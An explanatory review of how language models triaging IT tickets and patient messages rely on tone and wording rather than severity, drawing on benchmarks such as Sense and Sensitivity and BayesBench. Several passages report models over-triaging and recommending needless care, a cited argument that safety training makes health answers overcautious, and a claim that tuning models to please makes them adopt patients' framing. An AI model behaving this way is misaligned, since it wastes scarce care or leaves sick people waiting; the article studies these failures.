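# Surface-Cue Shortcuts in Language-Model Triage of Support Tickets, Incidents and Patients

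## What triage decides, and how wording can stand in for severity

Triage means sorting cases by how soon they need attention when nobody can handle all of them at once. In an emergency department, a nurse asks each arriving patient a few questions, takes a pulse and decides whether the patient needs to be seen immediately or can wait. An IT service desk also sorts problems by urgency, from locked accounts to failed servers. Large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now make these decisions from a written description.

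Some details in a description determine the *severity* of the case, meaning how much harm follows if it waits. The rest includes *surface cues*, which are features of wording, order or labelling that can change while the facts bearing on severity stay the same. A burst appendix is equally dangerous whether the patient mentions the pain offhand or writes in capital letters, so a model that ranks the offhand patient lower is relying on a surface cue. *Under-triage* means giving a case a lower priority than its severity warrants, which leaves a sick person waiting. *Over-triage* means giving it a higher priority than its severity warrants, which takes a bed or an engineer from somebody who needed them more.

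### Two schemes for deciding who goes first

According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of emergency departments in the United States use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI). Two emergency physicians, Richard Wuerz and David Eitel, devised it in 1998. The nurse assigns each patient a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent) by working through four questions in a fixed order.

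- Does the patient need a life-saving intervention right now, such as a breathing tube or a defibrillator? If so, the level is 1.
- Is the situation high-risk, is the patient newly confused, or is there severe pain or distress? Signs of a stroke count here, and so does a fever in somebody on chemotherapy. The level is 2.
- How many kinds of resource will the patient use before a doctor can decide what happens next? Ten blood tests count as one resource, and a blood test plus an X-ray as two. Two or more give level 3, one gives level 4, none gives level 5.
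- Do the vital signs look dangerous? For an adult the warning lines are a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute, or blood oxygen below 92%. Crossing one of them obliges the nurse to reconsider and perhaps to raise the level.

Two of the association's teaching cases show how the last question can change a patient's triage level. Two women, aged 28 and 34, arrive with the same complaint, generalised abdominal pain. The younger woman had her last period eight weeks ago, her heart rate is 120 and her blood pressure is 92/50. She moves up from level 3 to level 2 because she may be bleeding internally from a pregnancy outside the womb. The older woman is vomiting, but her heart rate is 102 and her blood pressure is normal, so she stays at level 3.

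Service desks usually work from a grid. Many follow ITIL, a body of guidance on running IT services, which separates *impact* (the effect of a problem on the organisation's work) from *urgency* (how quickly the organisation needs it fixed). Priority is where the two meet, in the account that the University of Alaska Anchorage's *Enterprise Service Management Priority Matrix* gives. People often write this as "priority = impact × urgency", though in practice staff look up a cell and multiply nothing. Lê and Ait Bachir (2025), in *Learning to Prioritize IT Tickets*, use a typical version:

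| | Whole system affected | Several users | One user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work blocked | 1 – Critical | 2 – High | 3 – Moderate |
| Work impaired | 2 – High | 3 – Moderate | 4 – Low |
| Inconvenience | 3 – Moderate | 4 – Low | 4 – Low |

The better policies tie each row to something a person can check. Under Saint Louis University's *ITS Response Times Based On Prioritization* (2021), urgency is high when a user cannot complete a key function of the job, medium when a workaround exists, and low when everything still works or the workaround is trivial. The University of Maine System's *TeamDynamix Ticket Application Priorities (urgency/impact) Matrix* adds that urgency is low if the damage grows only marginally with time. The label then buys a place in the queue. At Saint Louis University an emergency gets a response within 15 minutes and a fix within two hours, while a low-priority ticket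 may wait a day for a reply and five days for a solution. (ESI sets no such waiting times.)

Severity on a service desk depends partly on policy, so it is a little less objective than severity in medicine. The University of Alaska Anchorage warns staff about customers who mark a request for a new laser mouse "high priority" when the old one works fine, but under the same policy it treats requests from VIPs as more urgent than others. A job title is therefore relevant at that desk but could be only a surface cue at another, and an outsider would have to read the local rules to know which.

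### What a triage model receives and returns

In medicine the input is either a finished record or a conversation still under way. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested both in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*. In one setting the model received the whole emergency record as text, including the *chief complaint* (the main reason a patient gives for coming, usually stated first), the symptoms and the vital signs. In the other it received a growing transcript of a conversation between nurse and patient. In both settings it returned one ESI level. For service tickets, Lê and Ait Bachir worked with about 26,000 real examples and used a small language model they had trained for this task rather than a general chatbot. They gave it each ticket's title, description, category, department, equipment details and two dates. The model returned an impact level and an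 urgency level, and they computed a confidence score from the gap between the two top-scoring answers.

A label does little by itself if a nurse or support worker can overrule it. An *agent* has permission to act on the label. It may route the case to a team, escalate it by paging an engineer or sending a patient to hospital, or close it with an answer and a link. TickIt, for example, is an LLM system that identifies cloud-support tickets that need escalation. When more of these steps run without a person, fewer people see a wrong label before it takes effect. Wrongly closing a case is probably the worst of these errors, because nobody is looking at the case anymore.

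Researchers often score such systems with *quadratic weighted kappa* (QWK), which measures agreement on an ordered scale, corrected for chance. Each disagreement is weighted by the square of the distance between the two levels, so calling a level 1 patient level 5 counts 16 times as much as calling that patient level 2. QWK is 1 minus the ratio of the total weighted disagreement to the total expected by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Srirag and colleagues tested six models on complete records and measured scores between 0.59 and 0.70, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. Three expert clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.94, but they worked from 50 simulated conversations instead of records.

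QWK penalises under-triage and over-triage equally, and it gives only a small penalty to errors of one level, some of which can kill. For example, in *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test built on Nigerian primary care, the small model Llama 3.1 8B sent none of the 100 emergency patients home, but it gave 77 of them a same-day referral when they needed an immediate one. For bacterial meningitis or severe sepsis, that delay is likely to be fatal.

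The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. In Lê and Ait Bachir's results, the F1 score, which balances misses against false alarms at each level, was much lower for urgency than for impact (70% against 87%). But weighted kappa, which penalizes small errors less than large ones, was higher for urgency (0.86 against 0.82), partly because about four in five urgency errors were only one level off.

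### The same facts in two wordings

Here are an invented ticket and a patient adapted from the 28-year-old above. Each row is a *minimal pair*, meaning two versions of one case that differ only in the feature being tested, here the tone.

| | Calm | Alarmed | Priority on the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | "The second monitor on my desk stopped working this morning. I can do everything on the laptop screen." | "URGENT!!! The second monitor on my desk stopped working this morning, what a DISASTER! I can do everything on the laptop screen but PLEASE send someone!" | One user, inconvenience: 4 – Low |
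| Patient (heart rate 120, blood pressure 92/50) | "I'm 28. My stomach aches all over. My last period was eight weeks ago." | "Please, please help me. I'm 28, my stomach aches all over, my last period was eight weeks ago and I'm so frightened!" | ESI 2 |

A model may over-triage the ticket because it sounds alarmed and under-triage the patient because they sound calm. A controlled edit that changes alarmed wording to calm wording, or the reverse, is called a *perturbation*. Most experiments on this subject make such edits and check whether the output changes.

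The principle behind them has a compact form. Let *Y* be the true priority and *F* the style of the description. If *Y* depends only on the facts, then

P(*Y* | facts, *F*) = P(*Y* | facts),

and changing *F* alone should not change the output. This is the *invariance condition*, which Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, also use for their medical test.

The condition describes the true priority, though, and a model has to infer the facts from text. Style can help with that. "Worst pain ever" is stronger evidence of severe pain when it comes from somebody who rarely complains than from a person who describes every ache that way. A model that ignored style entirely would treat both messages alike and get one of them wrong.

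Distress can also be evidence of severity. The Emergency Nurses Association tells nurses to consider level 2 for anyone who rates their pain at 7 out of 10 or more, and lists acute grief and suicidal thoughts as reasons for level 2. It also tells them to check the patient's report against what they observe, and it lets a patient with an uncomplicated limb injury and pain of 10 out of 10 wait, with ice and painkillers. A model that has only a typed message cannot check the report this way. So if it scores the frightened version of the abdominal patient slightly higher than the calm one, that is not obviously a mistake, though the same difference would plainly be a mistake for the monitor.

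Researchers therefore need a way to check that an edit hasn't changed severity. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had doctors judge both the original and rewritten cases, with no doctor seeing two versions of the same case. They then repeated their analysis on only the cases where the doctors' majority recommendation stayed the same. This tests whether models change their recommendations when doctors do not, rather than whether a rewrite is strictly irrelevant. The researchers acknowledge that the check is imperfect, because the doctors gave yes-or-no answers and a case can become somewhat more worrying without changing the answer.

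### Why a trained system leans on cues

It would be natural to assume that a good enough training process weeds out reliance on tone. A small calculation suggests otherwise. Suppose true severity is a number *S* with variance 1. The system cannot see *S*. It has a noisy reading of the facts, *S* + *e*, where the noise *e* has variance *v*, and it has a cue *C*, say how alarmed the writer sounds, which also has variance 1 and correlates *r* with *S*. The noise is independent of both. Ordinary regression looks for the weights *a* on the reading and *b* on the cue that make the average squared error smallest. They must satisfy

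*a*(1 + *v*) + *br* = 1 and *ar* + *b* = *r*,

and the solution is

*a* = (1 − *r*²) / (1 + *v* − *r*²), *b* = *rv* / (1 + *v* − *r*²).

With *r* = 0.5, the weights change with the noise as follows:

| Noise in reading the facts (*v*) | Weight on the facts (*a*) | Weight on the cue (*b*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

When the system reads the facts perfectly, it gives the cue no weight, even though the cue still correlates with severity. As its reading gets worse, it gives the cue more weight. At *v* = 3, it gives the tone twice as much weight as the content.

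At *v* = 1, using the cue cuts the average squared error from 0.50 to 0.43, so a developer who looked only at average accuracy would keep it. But it makes the estimates worse for people whose cue doesn't match their severity. For example, a patient might be two units sicker than average but write one unit more calmly than average. Without the cue, the system would estimate this patient's severity at 1.0 on average, which is already too low. With the cue, the average estimate falls to 0.57.

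The gain also depends on the correlation holding. If the same system moves to a clinic where tone is unrelated to severity, its error rises to 0.59, worse than if it had never used the cue. An LLM is not a regression on two variables, and nobody sets its weights by hand, but the example shows that a system can rely on wording without having any special flaw. Training for accuracy is enough to produce this reliance if the facts are hard to read and the cue is usually right.

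### Shortcut learning before and after LLMs

A learned reliance of this kind is a *shortcut*: it often gives the right answer but fails when the cue doesn't match the severity. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), the standard account, brought together failures that researchers had mostly treated as separate. Image classifiers recognised cows well on grass but not on a beach, because grass had been a good predictor of "cow" in the training photographs. A pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from the hospitals it had learned from and poorly on those from new ones. It had learned to tell which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the picture, and how common pneumonia was there.

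Geirhos and colleagues explain why ordinary testing misses this. Developers usually test on a random part of their data, where the cows still stand on grass. The shortcut and the intended rule then score equally well, and only data that differ systematically from the training set can distinguish them. They add that larger datasets do not eliminate shortcuts, because a systematic bias remains in a bigger sample.

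Service-desk data also contain shortcuts. Lê and Ait Bachir's model used the time between a ticket's submission and its latest resolution date as an input. At a desk that sets deadlines by priority, as Saint Louis University does, that interval would nearly reveal the ticket's priority.

The classic case for language is *natural language inference*, the task of determining whether a premise makes a hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it should have done no better than guessing, which gets about 34% right, but it got 67% right on one large dataset, SNLI, and about 53% on another, MultiNLI.

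The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses left patterns in their wording. When asked for a false statement, they often just negated something, so "nobody" and "never" came to signal a contradiction. The more capable models of the day had evidently learned the same patterns, since one that scored 86.5% on SNLI overall scored 72.7% on the items that the premise-blind classifier got wrong. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports similar patterns in datasets that LLMs wrote, so using a model to write the examples does not solve the problem. A triage system trained on synthetic cases could therefore learn such patterns too.

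Those classifiers were small, and each learned one task. A general model with far wider training does better, up to a point. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a question that spread on social media, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many chatbots recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. Li and colleagues put versions of the question to seven open-weight models, varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking a short distance is sensible.

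In all seven models, distance affected the answer about as much for the car wash as for coffee. It would have had no effect at the car wash if the need for the car governed the answer. Instead, that need only shifted the whole curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount. This is close to the structure of the regression above, with a cue and a fact each contributing a weighted share to the answer.

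They then wrote 100 minimal pairs in which a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, removes the need for the more cautious choice. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the cautious option in 80% to 100% of trials where it was needed. They also chose it in 12% to 39% of trials where it was not, compared with 10% for human raters. Claude Opus 4.6 always chose it when it was needed, but also chose it in 18% of trials where it was not. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, distinguished the two versions about as well as people did. These everyday dilemmas with two options are quite different from triage, but in triage too, a high score on cases that all need caution may only mean that the model is always cautious.

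Shortcuts can also form later in training, when a model learns to use tools by trial and reward. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) planted a meaningless tag in factual questions, where a web search helps. After training, putting the same tag on maths problems increased needless searches by 19.9 points on one set of problems and 39.2 on another. The reverse experiment planted tags suggesting computer code in maths problems. The training data had the same imbalance, but the tags had almost no effect on one set of factual questions and a small effect on another. A correlation in the data is evidently not enough to predict which shortcut a model will learn.

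### Where the problem could come from in triage

An organisation that trains a model on its own past decisions passes on whatever influenced them. In medicine, it is well established that these decisions reflect more than severity. Studies cited by the Emergency Nurses Association put nurses' accuracy with ESI at 59%, and one found that Black patients in the US veterans' health system received less urgent levels than white patients. There is less evidence for service desks. Lê and Ait Bachir attribute their lower F1 score on urgency to labels that are more subjective and "influenced by user behavior", which is plausible, but they did not test it. Triage models probably learn to rely on wording from such labels, given the experience with SNLI, but this is still a conjecture. It also applies mainly to systems trained on an organisation's own records, since a general chatbot with a triage prompt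 has not been trained on them.

Another possible cause is that models see too few emergencies in training that do not look like emergencies to learn these exceptions. Heart attacks, for example, can cause fatigue, nausea or weakness without chest pain. Trained nurses miss atypical cases too. The Emergency Nurses Association cites a study in which 52% of patients over 80 with abdominal pain were under-triaged. The ticket data give the rarity explanation mixed support. One urgency level made up under 5% of the tickets, and only 27 of its 278 test tickets were classified correctly. Another level was slightly rarer, but 147 of its 236 test tickets were classified correctly, so rarity alone cannot explain the difference.

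The most popular explanation is that developers train models towards caution. *Position* (2025) argues that safety training makes health answers overcautious and that this is itself harmful, for example to people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Many tests do find over-triage. Gourabathina and colleagues found that most of their five models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and *ALLMTS* (2026), which re-ran two earlier triage methods on GPT-5.2, reports over-triage in 20% and 24% of 50 scenarios, against under-triage in 10% and 18%. The cause is less certain, and Gourabathina and colleagues offer training for helpfulness and harmlessness only as "one explanation".

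Not all models over-escalate, however. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), GPT-5-mini identified only 42% of emergencies while referring 8% of the patients who were not emergencies, which is the opposite of caution. That paper attributes much of the unsafe default behaviour it studied to the fact that nobody had told the model how to weigh a missed emergency against a needless referral. *IyawoBench v2.0* found strong over-escalation in Claude Sonnet 4.6 but under-triage in Llama 3.1 8B.

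Caution alone would not explain sensitivity to wording. A model that raised every patient by one level would over-triage badly and still satisfy the invariance condition, because the calm and alarmed versions would rise together. For wording to matter, training has to make the model respond to how people present themselves. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that it does, because a model tuned to please will tend to accept the user's own framing, and patients often open with "it is probably just stress". The paper cites evidence that tuning a model to be warmer can raise its error rate, especially when the user expresses distress. That evidence comes from consequential tasks in general, and the paper's extension of it to triage has not yet been tested. If it holds, the same tendency to agree would move a frightened patient up the queue and a self-effacing one down it.

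## How a patient phrases a message

A nurse at a triage desk can look at the patient and take a pulse, but staff who answer a clinic's messages have only the text and sometimes a medical record. Many clinics run a *patient portal*, a website through which patients write to their doctors, and the number of messages has grown so much that researchers have linked it to physician burnout. Language models could help sort these messages, but phrasing is more likely to mislead a model here than at the desk, because the patient chooses almost every word the model reads.

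### Sorting a clinic's messages

One approach is to give each message a label for what should happen next. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, use four:

- *Self-care*: the patient can manage at home.
- *Schedule-visit*: the patient needs an ordinary appointment.
- *Urgent-clinician-review*: a clinician should look at the case within 24 to 48 hours.
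- *Emergency-referral*: the patient needs emergency care now.

The two researchers tested six models on 300 questions from a medical consultation website. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed the reference labels and the researchers revised 38% of them without a clinician, so the scores are only a rough guide. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5 with 12 worked examples in its prompt, reached an F1 score of 0.475, averaged equally over the four labels. A much smaller model trained on 700 machine-labelled questions reached 0.378, and the two confidence intervals overlapped. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.404 but under-triaged only 5.3% of the patients, the lowest rate of any model, so a clinic mainly worried about missing emergencies might reasonably prefer it.

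Urgent-clinician-review was the hardest label. No leading model scored above 0.341 on it, and when two models agreed on it, they were right only about a quarter of the time. Zhou and Li suspect that short messages leave out information needed for this decision, such as whether a symptom is getting worse. In the regression described earlier, a system relies most on a cue when it reads the facts badly, so phrasing should matter most for these in-between cases. Zhou and Li did not test this prediction, since they did not vary the phrasing.

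In *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026) show a model two messages and ask which patient a doctor should see first. They compare messages instead of labelling each one because clinicians disagree about what counts as "urgent", and because labels don't rank the messages within a class. Their benchmark, PMR-Bench, contains 1,569 messages from three sources. Most (1,121) are posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer health questions. Another 388 are real portal messages from a large American hospital, each with a list of the patient's diagnoses and medicines. The team wrote the remaining 60 and paired them with real, anonymised records, so that other researchers could use them.

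The correct answers for the Reddit posts and the hospital messages come from clinicians' replies, which a language model rated on a six-level scale. Advice to go to the emergency department was level 1, advice on home treatment was level 5, and level 6 meant that the patient needed nothing. For the handwritten messages, triage nurses and physicians compared every pair directly. Two of them judged the same 20 pairs and agreed on 17.

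The comparison itself takes two steps, because models tend to favour whichever message comes first or second. Gatto and colleagues ask whether message *b* is more urgent than message *a*, then swap the two and ask again. The difference

η = P("yes, *b* is more urgent") − P("yes, *a* is more urgent")

decides the winner: *b* if η is positive, *a* if it is negative. An inbox of 30 messages has 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs, and the messages with the most and clearest wins go to the top.

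They also trained models for the job in two ways. The first teaches a model to answer "yes" or "no" correctly. The second, UrgentReward, teaches a model to give higher scores to more urgent messages. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, in which message *i* outranks message *j* with probability 1 / (1 + exp(*s*ⱼ − *s*ᵢ)), where *s* is a message's score. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ordered correctly. Guessing would get 50%.

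| Model | Reddit posts | Handwritten messages | Hospital messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 74 | 67 | 68 |
| MedGemma-27B, no extra training | 76 | 72 | 68 |
| GPT-OSS, no extra training | 77 | 59 | 63 |
| UrgentReward, 8B | 85 | 71 | 74 |
| MedGemma-27B, trained on yes/no answers | 88 | 73 | 77 |

Pairs of patients with similar urgency lower these figures. On the handwritten messages, the trained MedGemma ordered 93% of pairs correctly when the two patients were at least four levels apart, but only 60% when they were at the same level or one level apart.

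In every experiment, Gatto and colleagues warned every model in the prompt that some patients sound more urgent than they are, and added, "Medical urgency must be based on objective medical content, not tone." Because they never tested the models without this warning, the results cannot show whether it helped. Tone could also have affected the benchmark's labels, which came from clinicians' replies to the same messages. If a frightened post drew a more cautious reply, the benchmark counts that caution as severity.

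One experiment suggests that the models depend heavily on the patient's own words. When Gatto and colleagues removed the medical records from the handwritten set, the trained Qwen3-32B went from 69% to 70%, UrgentReward stayed at 71%, and GPT-OSS improved from 59% to 62%. Only MedGemma got worse, from 73% to 70%. The nurses and physicians, by contrast, often used the record to break ties between patients of similar urgency. A model that makes little use of the record has less information to correct for a misleading message.

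### Rewriting the message and keeping the symptoms

In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of phrasing by changing it while keeping the rest the same, using 800 medical texts. They told a small model, Llama-3-8B, to make patients sound unsure, with words such as "kind of" and "maybe", or more expressive, with words such as "wow" and "really". They also swapped or removed the patient's gender, and turned some cases into dialogues and summaries. Four language models and 36 medical students then answered three yes-or-no questions about each text: whether the patient can manage at home, should come in, and needs a test, a referral or some other resource.

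The models recommended home care far less often than the students did, by about 37 percentage points on average. Gourabathina and colleagues also concluded that the models' answers were less stable than the students' when gender or style changed. (Summaries had the opposite effect, moving the students and not the models.) They measured stability with *mutual information*, which describes how much the answer to the original text reveals about the answer to the edited one:

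I = Σ P(*a*, *b*) log [ P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*)) ],

where *a* is the original answer, *b* is the answer after the edit, and the sum runs over all four combinations of yes and no.

Mutual information is a poor measure of stability because it also depends on how much the answers vary between patients. Suppose a model recommends home care to 2 patients in 100 and gives the same answers after every edit. It is perfectly stable, but its mutual information is only 0.14 bits. A student who recommends home care to 40 patients in 100 can reach 0.97 bits. The models' low scores may therefore partly reflect how rarely they recommended home care. The students also agreed with one another only modestly, which makes them a weak standard for comparison.

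*Sense and Sensitivity*, the larger study that followed, avoids both problems. Gourabathina and colleagues recruited ten physicians, who averaged 12 years' experience, and measured accuracy instead of mutual information. The 1,954 original cases and their rewrites made 6,232 scenarios in total. The physicians gave 7,356 sets of answers to the same three questions, covering 2,454 of the scenarios. Five models gave 226,191 responses. Three physicians read each original case, and their majority vote served as the correct answer for that case and all its rewrites.

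The researchers made four kinds of edit: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, making the tone more colourful and making the tone more uncertain. They first removed cases in which gender plainly mattered, such as pregnancy. They could edit tone only where a patient was speaking, in 195 posts from r/AskDocs and 100 messages to cancer clinics.

GPT-4o wrote the new versions under instructions not to use capital letters or the word "URGENT", and the changes were mild. In one example, a 28-year-old reports that their arms sometimes hurt when they sneeze. In the colourful version the arms "really sometimes hurt", and in the uncertain version "Should I be worried?!" becomes "I'm not sure if I should be worried?" The study therefore covers only small shifts in manner, and a panicked message could have a larger or different effect.

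GPT-4o answered 91.7% of the questions about the original cases correctly, slightly more than the physicians' 90.5%. A colourful tone lowered its accuracy by 10.11 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.91. DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy fell by more than 12 points under every kind of edit. MedGemma-27B's never fell by more than 3.62 points, but it started at 74.2%, the lowest score of all.

### How much of the loss is due to tone

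The physicians also became less accurate, and the gender edits lowered accuracy too. Both effects are easiest to see within a single source, so the next table shows average accuracy over the three questions for the r/AskDocs posts alone, in percent.

| | Original | Gender swapped | Gender removed | Colourful | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 88.1 | 83.7 | 83.5 | 83.1 | 85.2 |
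| GPT-4o | 89.9 | 84.5 | 82.8 | 79.8 | 81.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.1 | 78.2 | 80.4 | 80.8 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85.8 | 72.6 | 73.3 | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 73.2 | 57.9 | 55.4 | 61.2 | 61.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | 69.5 | 70.3 | 67.7 | 64.2 | 67.9 |

The physicians' scores fell by three to five points for every type of edit. Much of that drop may come from the scoring. Each physician's answers on the original posts counted towards the majority vote used as the answer key, which raised the physicians' scores. They had no such advantage on the edited posts. So the edits may have affected the physicians less than the table suggests, and the gap between them and GPT-4o may be wider.

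The gender columns are more awkward for a claim about tone. Gourabathina and colleagues report that GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen lost more from changes of tone than from changes of gender. However, they made the gender edits in all four of their sources, including exam questions in formal prose, and the tone edits only in the two that contain patients' own writing. On r/AskDocs alone the difference nearly disappears for Llama and Qwen. For GPT-4o some of it remains: colourful tone cost ten points, and the gender edits cost five and seven. On the cancer messages, though, removing gender cost GPT-4o 12.6 points, more than either change of tone. (With only 58 messages there, that figure is imprecise.)

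These models seem to be sensitive to rewriting in general, including changes in tone. Changing gender is an imperfect comparison, because sex can affect how likely a disease is even when the disease is not specific to one sex. A paraphrase that kept both tone and gender the same would be a better control. The distinction may not matter much to a clinic, since patients will phrase the same complaint in many ways and the answer shouldn't depend on the phrasing. It matters to anyone who hopes to fix the problem by teaching a model to ignore emotion.

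### Unnecessary care

Most of the models, as noted earlier, recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the edits often made this worse.

Plain accuracy hides much of it, because on each question one answer was so common that a model could score about 84% or 85% by always giving it. On whether the patient should come in, Llama-3.3-70B was right 89.5% of the time and the physicians 94.0%. The gap was wider in *balanced accuracy*, the average of the success rates on patients who should come in and on those who need not, where Llama scored 0.686 and the physicians 0.925. If most of the patients did need to come in, these figures imply that Llama called in about six in ten of those who did not, and the physicians about one in ten.

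Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B differed from the other models. Qwen2.5-32B was less prone than several others to deny patients home care, but under some edits it more often gave harmful answers on that question. DeepSeek-R1-32B frequently made both kinds of error, calling in people who were well and missing people who needed care.

A single kind of edit can also push the same models in opposite directions. One patient wrote about stomach pain after a spicy lunch. All five models agreed with the physicians that no tests were needed, but all five recommended tests once the message sounded less certain. Another patient had had difficulty and pain swallowing for a week, and the physicians recommended a visit and tests. When that message was made more hesitant, four of the five models dropped both recommendations. In this small sample, then, hedging did not consistently make the models less cautious.

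### Whether a change of tone changes the case

A physician could object that tone is part of the evidence, and that a model can reasonably change its answer in response to it. Distress can point to a serious condition, which the emergency nurses' rules account for, and a patient who hedges may really be less sure of the symptoms.

A more specific objection is that the rewriting altered the facts, and the stomach-pain message gives this some support. In the original, the patient mentions the spicy lunch and adds "so I guess that's probably why?" In the uncertain version, the lunch "could be contributing". The symptoms are the same, but the patient is less confident of a harmless explanation, which is a slightly better reason for a test. The edit to the swallowing message has the opposite effect. The patient originally asked whether the problem was a side effect of treatment, and now asks whether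 it is "likely" to be one.

Gourabathina and colleagues answer both objections by using the physicians as a reference. They compared the models' answers only on cases where the physicians' majority answer was the same for the original and edited versions. If tone had supplied real evidence, or if a rewrite had damaged the facts, the physicians should usually have noticed and changed their answer, which would have excluded the case. The filter removed 9% to 27% of the cases with edited tone, depending on the edit and the question.

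Much of the effect remained. On whether the patient should come in, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 86.8% under colourful tone and from 96.0% to 86.6% under uncertain tone. Its average loss over the three questions was a little more than five points for either edit, about half of its original loss from colourful tone. Qwen2.5-32B still lost nearly 15 points from colourful tone, almost as much as before. Llama-3.3-70B lost about four, and MedGemma-27B hardly changed.

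Gourabathina and colleagues also report that the physicians' own accuracy moved by only 0.8 points on these cases. The filter almost guaranteed a small change, because it removed every case in which the majority of physicians changed their answer. The figure therefore doesn't show that physicians ignore tone. The fall in the models' scores is the useful evidence here.

They then call the remaining loss a "conservative lower bound" on how far the models respond to surface features. The filter doesn't support so strong a claim, given the limits of yes-or-no answers that they acknowledge. Some of the models' changes could therefore be reasonable responses to small changes in evidence.

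It is harder to believe that most of them are. In the stomach-pain case, the evidence changed slightly and all five models reversed their answer, while the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. Removing a patient's gender also harmed Qwen's performance about as much as making the patient sound emotional, which would be unexpected if Qwen were responding carefully to signs of distress. The objection probably explains part of GPT-4o's loss and very little of Qwen's. The study cannot settle how models treat the tone of real patients' messages, because GPT-4o added the emotion and doubt to these messages afterwards. A real patient's manner may go together with age, illness and many other factors that bear on severity.

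### Patients who exaggerate and patients who play things down

If tone does carry information, the ideal is to use it correctly. A sensible reader works out what sort of reporter the patient is and adjusts. Samanta and colleagues tested whether models do this, in the triage part of *BayesBench*. They took 100 cases, divided equally among four levels (emergency, urgent, observation and routine), and split each into five to eight details. A language model playing the patient revealed one detail per message, in one of four styles:

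- The *accurate* patient reports symptoms faithfully and neutrally.
- The *hypochondriac* amplifies them and resists reassurance.
- The *minimizer* plays them down.
- The *cyberchondriac* has settled on a self-diagnosis, which may suggest the wrong level of urgency.

The correct adjustment follows from the rules of probability:

P(emergency | message) = Σ P(style | message) × P(emergency | message, style),

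where the sum runs over the possible styles. Take some invented numbers. One patient in ten has an emergency. Accurate patients write "worst pain ever" in 60% of emergencies and 3% of other cases, and hypochondriacs write it in 90% and 45%. From an accurate patient, the phrase raises the chance of an emergency from 10% to 69%. From a hypochondriac, it raises it only to 18%. A reader who is 80% sure that this patient is a hypochondriac, and otherwise thinks the patient accurate, should arrive at 0.8 × 18% + 0.2 × 69%, or about 28%.

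Samanta and colleagues tested seven models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 3 and 70 billion parameters. After each message, they asked one multiple-choice question about the patient's style and another about the urgency, and recorded the probability the model assigned to each option. They rotated the order of the options so that a preference for "A" or "B" would cancel out.

The larger models recognised the patient's style well. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest model gave the correct style a probability of about 0.80, compared with 0.25 for guessing, while the smallest stayed much closer to guessing. But the models' errors about urgency hardly changed between the first message and the last, even though they had more information about both the symptoms and the patient by then. The models that were best at recognising styles were not reliably the best at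 judging urgency.

Samanta and colleagues then took the style that the model had rated most likely, wrote it into the prompt and asked about urgency again. This reduced the error for several of the medium-sized and large models. Those models had already inferred the style but had not applied it when judging urgency. The gains were uneven, though, and no simple rule predicts which models will benefit.

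The models also made errors when patients did not exaggerate. They assigned between 54% and 95% of "urgent" cases to another level, mostly emergency. Larger models tended to call "observation" cases routine, while smaller ones tended to call them urgent. These errors have nothing to do with a patient's manner, and they match the trouble that Zhou and Li found with their own in-between label. The conversation format also had an effect. Five of the seven models gave the correct level a final probability 0.05 to 0.17 lower after talking with an accurate patient than after receiving the same details as a plain list. The two largest models showed no clear difference.

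The test was in some ways easier than real life. It gave the models four styles to choose from, whereas a model reading a clinic's inbox would first have to identify style as relevant. The simulated patients also kept to their assigned character throughout, but a real patient may exaggerate the pain and leave out the bleeding.

### Newer models

All the models in the tone experiments and in *BayesBench* are older than those in use in December 2026. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 date from 2024. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that newer models read patients' messages much better. It tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on material that included 362 of the Reddit posts from PMR-Bench. Five emergency physicians labelled each post afresh, choosing between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to an emergency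 department immediately.

The physicians disagreed on 133 of the posts, more than a third. On the posts with one clear answer, accuracy ranged from 37.2% for Llama 3.3 70B to 85.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Llama had seemed fairly consistent when the tone of a message changed, so a consistent model can evidently still be inaccurate. Across all the sources in *AcuityBench*, Llama chose too urgent a level for 84% of the patients who could safely have stayed at home.

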